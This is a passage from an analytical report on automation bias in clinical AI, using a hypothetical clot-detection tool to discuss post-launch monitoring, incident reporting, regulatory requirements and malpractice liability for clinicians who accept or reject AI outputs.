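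*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, a pilot study by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues at a cancer centre in Cyprus, compared the AI's outlines with the final ones for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. It scored how closely the surfaces of the two outlines agreed, where 1 means that they match and lower scores mean more editing. For 13 of 14 structures, the four radiographers edited less in routine use than staff had when the department first evaluated the software. For the brain, only one of the four still made corrections similar to those in the evaluation.

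The researchers showed the radiographers these results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means they edited much more. Doolan and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced automation bias. That is plausible, but the radiographer may also have made unnecessary changes because someone was watching, and ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasted.

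A decline in editing can be harmless, because staff who are evaluating new software may correct tiny deviations that make no difference to treatment and later learn to leave them alone. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that geometric scores have very limited clinical relevance and considers the effect on the radiation dose more informative, though it takes longer to measure. A department that sees editing decline could therefore have someone outline a sample of the organs without seeing the AI's version, and calculate whether the uncorrected differences would have changed the dose. If they would not, the radiographers may have become more efficient.

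### Planted cases in routine work

The Royal College of Radiologists also mentions deliberately introduced errors as a way to assess bias. Planted errors work before launch, as the radiotherapy experiments showed, and a hospital can keep using them afterwards. For the clot finder, the hospital would add old scans to the ordinary worklist, choosing ones with known clots that the software had missed. About 80 such scans in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the radiologists' miss rate from 20% to 40%. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 13 hours, far less than re-reading thousands of real scans to find the same number of misses.

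Planted scans can also make the measured miss rate lower than it would be without the test. If a hospital adds 80 of them to 5,000 real unflagged scans, the share that contain a clot rises from about one in 87 to one in 37. Radiologists who find clots more often will probably look harder. That extra vigilance is welcome, but it lasts only as long as the testing. Radiologists may also learn to recognise the planted scans, for instance because these patients have no earlier images.

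The tests carry their own risks. A planted report must never reach a real patient's record or a ward, and a planted scan should not delay an urgent real one. Radiologists should know that the hospital runs such tests. Managers should use the results to change workloads or displays. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, staff will have a strong reason to look for the planted scans.

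### Oversight after launch

Published accounts of clinical AI contain little information about whether anyone does this monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, without naming the review. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because a hospital may monitor its software without describing the arrangements in a paper. Even if the 12 were a random sample, up to about a quarter of all such studies could describe a formal mechanism and the review could still plausibly have found none.

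*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a broader survey of reviews, concludes more cautiously that the literature specifies governance after deployment incompletely and offers little mature evidence from routine care. *From Algorithm to Bedside* blames a lack of money and weak incentives, arguing that surveillance and recalibration are essential but rarely funded and even more rarely compulsory.

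*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a deployed system that combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The paper describes such working examples as rare and argues that hospitals cannot rely only on later audits or users' complaints to monitor quality. Complaints are an especially poor guide to over-reliance because a clinician who has accepted a wrong output has noticed nothing to complain about. The Veterans Affairs technicians who learned of broken rules mainly from volunteers had the same problem.

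### What incident reports leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reported deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while clinicians and patients can choose to report others. Incident reports can reveal failures that analysts overlooked, such as the omitted antibiotic doses that two FMEA teams did not list.

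Incident reports cannot show how often a failure happens, because many events go unreported and nobody records how many times clinicians used the device without trouble. A low count may reflect poor detection. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans a year, the software misses 100 clots, and the radiologists miss 40 of those. Ten patients come to serious harm. Five return to the same hospital, and for three of them someone looks at the old scan and sees the clot. For only one of those three does someone also check what the software had displayed and file a report, so 40 missed clots and ten serious injuries produce a single report.

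If the radiologists read more carefully and missed only 20 clots, the department would, by the same reasoning, file an average of one report every two years. The chance of filing no report in any one year would be about 61% for this careful department and about 37% for the careless one. A year without reports is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of department the hospital has.

Over-reliance is particularly unlikely to be recorded as the cause of an incident. When a radiologist overlooks a clot that the software did not flag, the hospital sees a missed diagnosis. It may send the case to the radiology department for review and never treat it as a device problem. If the software misses no more clots than its specification allows, it has not malfunctioned. To attribute the miss to over-reliance, an investigator would need to know that the radiologist would have found the clot without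 the software. The record of a single case cannot establish that, and the radiologist may not know either.

Better records would narrow the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends keeping the software version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation where the output materially affected care, so that someone can reconstruct the event. For the clot finder, the hospital would also need to record when the flag appeared, what the screen showed, how long the queue was and whether the radiologist had opened the scan before the software finished. An investigator could then report, for example, that a radiologist signed an unflagged scan after 90 seconds with 40 others waiting. This would not prove what the radiologist was thinking, but it would describe conditions the hospital can change.

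Someone must also be responsible for investigating incidents. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) examines documented cases, including IBM Watson for Oncology and the Epic Sepsis Model. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear or poorly implemented responsibility for clinical AI, including its monitoring and correction, and proposes assigning these duties, along with incident investigation and communication with patients, across the life of the system.

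Hospitals cannot rely on trials to fill the gaps in incident reports. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

### Revising the hazard analysis

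A hospital can decide before launch which events will reopen the hazard analysis. It also needs to measure baseline reading times and unaided miss rates then, because nobody can measure them a year later.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| New software version | Run both versions on the same past scans, then test radiologists on the clots that the new version misses |
| New patients, users or way of delivering flags | Trace the path from flag to treatment again, and check that the radiologist's reading still comes before treatment |
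| Sharp fall in reading time or overrides | Run planted scans, with results separated by shift |
| Higher miss rate on planted scans | Update the risk estimate and look for the cause in workload, display and feedback |
| Serious missed diagnosis | Recover what the software displayed, and look for the same conditions in other cases |

The people who review these results need the power to act on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes giving a group of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers the authority to restrict or suspend the software and demand updates.

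Switching the software off may become less safe the longer it is used. In the earlier count of 1,000 scans with a clot, radiologists missed 100 clots without the software and 58 with it. Suppose, as a deliberately severe test, that a year of use reduces the share of clots they find by themselves by 21%, the relative fall in the Polish colonoscopy study. Without the software they would then miss about 290. With it they would miss about 71, if they also became 21% less likely to find the clots it fails to flag and dismissed no more correct flags than before. On these assumptions, a hospital that switched the software off in an emergency would miss nearly three times as many clots as it did before launch. It would need extra readers ready before it could safely switch the software off.

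## What regulators require and how liability affects reliance

Few rules require anyone to test whether clinicians catch an AI's errors. Most texts that govern medical software call for manufacturers to consider how people will use the product, but they differ in how far manufacturers must consider over-reliance.

### Misuse, over-trust and use error

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse and analyse the resulting hazards. The standard does not mention over-reliance, but skimming unflagged scans probably counts as such misuse. The standard also requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control measure works. A manufacturer that relies on the radiologist's review to catch clots the AI misses should therefore have evidence that it does. However, the manufacturer can avoid this requirement by treating the review as part of normal clinical practice,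 leaving it off the list of control measures, and assuming a low probability of harm.

In 2023 the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published a joint guide, known as TIR34971 or BS 34971, to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It lists over-trust as a risk, along with conditions that encourage it, such as a heavy workload and a user's lack of self-confidence. Because it is guidance, it adds no requirements to the standard.

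The usability standard, IEC 62366-1, requires tests with users. It defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Manufacturers must identify use errors that could cause harm, then watch representative users attempt the relevant tasks with the finished product. The standard leaves two gaps for over-reliance. It does not cover "abnormal use", a deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably prevent through the user interface, and a manufacturer could try to put skimming in that category. The manufacturer also chooses the test scenarios. If the software is right in all of them, the test can show that radiologists understand the display but not that they catch the software's errors.

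Human factors tests are usually small. FDA's guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group. If 15 radiologists each read one scan with a clot that the software had missed, and all 15 found it, radiologists' true miss rate on such scans could still be as high as 18%.

US rules require more of software that marks abnormalities on images. The manufacturer must show that readers who follow the instructions for use perform better with the software than without it. But average performance can improve even when the software introduces new errors, and this evidence doesn't cover readers who skim instead of following the instructions. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA also asked manufacturers to consider the risks of users lacking information or misunderstanding it.

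### Independent review and the definition of a device

In the United States, some decision support is not legally a medical device, so its maker needs no FDA review before selling it and has no duty to report injuries to the agency. The current guidance, FDA (2026), dated 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria Congress set for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a health professional's decision. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

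The clot finder analyses CT images, so it is a device whatever its maker claims about the radiologist's review. That claim does matter for software that works from the patient's record. For example, FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking history and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

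The agency took a similar position on urgent decisions in 2022, under a different criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach is unchanged and that FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that FDA made the main revision on 6 January without seeking public comment, and calls this unusual for changes of this size.

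In the guidance, FDA recognises that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. FDA uses the concept to decide which software falls outside regulation, but does not ask the makers of that software to measure automation bias. It recommends that they describe the algorithm, data and validation results in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. It adds that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

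Experiments suggest that clinicians may over-rely on a recommendation even when they can review its basis. The dermatologists who used CORA could see the texts behind each answer, yet they sometimes gave up right answers for its wrong ones, especially when a citation seemed to support them. Most physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study could not describe the validation they had read about. FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but experiments on time pressure do not consistently support this, and physicists missed about a third of serious errors in radiotherapy plans even with no emergency to deal with. Excluding software for urgent situations is still sensible, because a clinician with no time cannot check anything, but having enough time does not guarantee a good check.

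The fourth criterion also does not protect against errors already in the input. FDA generally counts a radiology report, or a summary of another product's marks, as medical information that unregulated software may use. Suppose the radiologist reports a streak of dye as a clot, and a second program recommends how long the patient should stay on an anticoagulant. A doctor can check every step from the report to the recommendation, find no fault, and continue a treatment the patient never needed.

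### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a binding law, explicitly addresses automation bias. Providers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people to understand its limits, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness is a weak safeguard because clinicians may not notice that an output has swayed them, and a manufacturer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Article 14 requires a stronger safeguard, separate confirmation by two people, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

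Two other articles add related requirements. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and to test the system, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of the three articles specifically requires a provider to measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs.

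These duties do not yet apply to the clot finder. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an unchanged clot finder could stay exempt after 2028.

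The rules for devices may change again before then. The trade body MedTech Europe (2026) wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the existing device regulations, and complained that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. But Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) cites a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the primary framework for medical AI.

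| Text | Analysis of over-reliance | Test with users | Warning or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Required where it is foreseeable misuse | Not specifically; the manufacturer must verify its control measures | Allowed, but ranks last |
| TIR34971 / BS 34971 | Recommended, under the name over-trust | Not required | Adds no duty |
| IEC 62366-1 | Required where it amounts to a use error that could cause harm | Required, but not specifically with wrong outputs | Not enough by itself |
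| FDA guidance on decision support | Not requested | "In some cases" | Recommended in detail |
| FDA rule for software that marks images | Not specifically | Evidence that readers improve on average | Instructions for use |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Partly, through risks from missing or unclear information | Recommended, depending on the device | Recommended |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Required as foreseeable misuse, from August 2028 for devices | Testing required, but not specifically with clinicians | Users must be able to remain aware of automation bias |

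### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

None of these texts specifies who is liable when a clinician accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one. Liability law determines that, and it may also affect how clinicians respond to the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November news story, reports on a series of mock-jury experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. The main experiment was published in NEJM AI on 22 May 2025.

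More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. When an AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half did when the AI had missed it too. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, more than when it had not.

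Information about the software's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. For the clot finder, that rate would be 10 in 865. A radiologist who had rejected one of the clot finder's flags would instead want jurors to know that 45 of its 135 flags are false.

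A second experiment, published in March 2026, varied whether a radiologist read a scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants learned that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had reported none. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same injury in both cases, so the difference reflects how participants judged the procedure. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect radiologists in court, although the evidence that it protects patients is small and mixed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the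 effect is unknown when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard dose or an unusual one five times as large, and an AI had recommended one or the other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. The table groups the ratings by the dose the patient received, to separate the effect of the AI's advice from that of the treatment.

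| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, US adults rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had agreed in the 2020 survey, but only 0.42 points higher in the 2023 survey. The advantage may be shrinking as people get used to medical AI, although two surveys are too few to establish a trend. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement made a clear difference only for the unusual dose, which is when a doctor most needs support for the decision. This suggests that the AI's agreement can also influence expert witnesses.

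All these participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The cases also all ended in harm. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false flag never appears in such an experiment or in court, so the law offers no reward for correctly disagreeing with the AI to offset the punishment for disagreeing wrongly.

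### Whether clinicians respond to the threat

Clinicians worry that AI recommendations could expose them to legal action. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one respondent feared that patients would sue over "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Three of the 20 professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* raised the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* feared lawsuits for failing to act on a risk score, or for acting too slowly. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so any disagreement stays on record.

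None of these studies shows that fear of a lawsuit changes what a clinician writes in a report. There is some evidence that it doesn't, since only 2 of the 65 radiologists surveyed for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression. But radiologists can distrust a flag and still act on it to protect themselves against a lawsuit. Bernstein is concerned that they will order extra scans and examinations, which cost money and worry patients.

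A calculation shows how legal risk could change a decision. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 5% chance that a flagged streak is a clot. As before, one in four patients with an untreated clot comes to serious harm, and suppose that 2% of patients given an unneeded anticoagulant bleed badly. Rejecting the flag is safer for the patient, because the chance of serious harm is 1.25% if the radiologist rejects it (5% × 25%) and 1.9% if the radiologist accepts it (95% × 2%).

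Suppose every harmed patient sues. Jurors find against the radiologist in 73% of cases after a wrong rejection, as in the brain bleed experiment, and in 40% after a wrong acceptance, which is an invented figure. The radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit is then 0.91% after rejecting the flag and 0.76% after accepting it. With these risks of harm, rejecting the flag is safer for the patient but legally riskier for the radiologist whenever jurors are more than about one and a half times as likely to condemn a wrong rejection as a wrong acceptance.

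### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may draw blame away from AI systems, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. NHS guidance in England requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Yet the clinician did not help design the software, may not know which patients it works poorly for, and cannot see how it reached its recommendation. They can only accept the output or set it aside and work largely as before.

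Negligence law makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the manufacturer in England has to prove that the product was defective, which takes expensive expertise when the product is an opaque model. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer is liable for the negligence and able to pay. The doctor could try to recover part of the cost from the software company, but would face the same problems of proof, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

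In 2024 the EU adopted a product liability directive that treats software as a product and makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect in technically complex cases. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive gives patients in the EU a more realistic claim against the manufacturer without removing their claim against the clinician.

Lawton and colleagues prefer software that predicts the results of different treatments and leaves the recommendation to the doctor and patient. They believe clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. This approach may be fairer, but Hussain and colleagues' experiment suggests that predictions can also strongly sway decisions.

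In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her to use an AI that outperforms the average cardiologist. She follows plausible but wrong advice from it. They argue that hospitals can predict such over-reliance and that it is usually not negligent. Under a no-fault scheme like New Zealand's, the patient would receive compensation for an unexpected injury without having to prove fault. Staff would also have less reason to hide mistakes, which could improve incident reporting. However, such schemes tend to cost more, and critics say they weaken the deterrent effect of litigation.

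### The case for keeping responsibility with the clinician

Someone has to be accountable for the patient's care, and only the clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and notice that an output makes no sense. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, defends the World Health Organization's principle that humans should make the final decision, and argues that the clinical expert should keep authority and accountability. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a doctor who sits back and trusts the machine is still at fault if the patient dies.

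Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to check the AI's output. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. A broad law of this kind could protect a radiologist who signs off fifty scans the AI did not flag without looking at them. Even Holm and colleagues accept that a clinician who follows obviously flawed advice can be negligent.

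The threat of a lawsuit can only affect what the clinician controls. Some clots are hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect, and the threat would not make them easier to see. If skimming is the only way to clear the queue, the threat would frighten radiologists without giving them more time. It makes more sense to hold the radiologist responsible for a careless reading, the hospital for a workload that prevents a careful one, and the manufacturer for undisclosed weaknesses in the software. The association's other demands fit this division, since it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Published error rates would help radiologists judge a flag and, if they reject it, later explain why to a jury.

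### Legal pressure as a cause in a harm path

An analyst can treat fear of a lawsuit like any other working condition. "Medicolegal concerns" is too vague for a hazard log. The entry needs to include a specific action, a mechanism and a way to test whether that mechanism operates in the department.

| Method | How to enter legal pressure for the clot finder |
|---|---|
| STPA | A belief behind an unsafe control action: the radiologist reports a streak as a clot because a rejected flag would stay on record |
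| FMEA | A separate cause of a false report of embolism, with its own occurrence score |
| Bow-tie | A degradation factor that weakens the radiologist's reading of flagged scans |
| FRAM | A control on the reporting function, alongside the reading rules and the manager's count of reports |

The analyst should also look for the opposite effect on unflagged scans. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, so radiologists may feel they have less to lose by agreeing with the AI when it flags nothing. Half of the participants still sided with the patient in that situation, so this pressure is weaker than the fear of rejecting a flag.

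Deleting the flags once the radiologist signs the report would remove some of the pressure, but investigators need those records after a missed clot. A better requirement is to store each flag with the software's measured rate of false flags and the radiologist's reason for rejecting the flag. The reporting form should let radiologists give a reason quickly, for example by selecting "contrast streak" from a list. When radiologists read a scan before seeing the software's output, the hospital could also save that first reading with a time stamp.

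The hospital can test whether legal pressure affects how often radiologists accept false flags by mixing old scans with known false flags into their work. The screen would say that the flag will stay in the permanent record for a random half of these scans, and that the system will delete it for the other half. If radiologists accept 20% of the false flags in one group and 40% in the other, about 80 scans per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A clear difference would justify listing legal pressure in the hazard log as a measured cause, along with the size of its effect.
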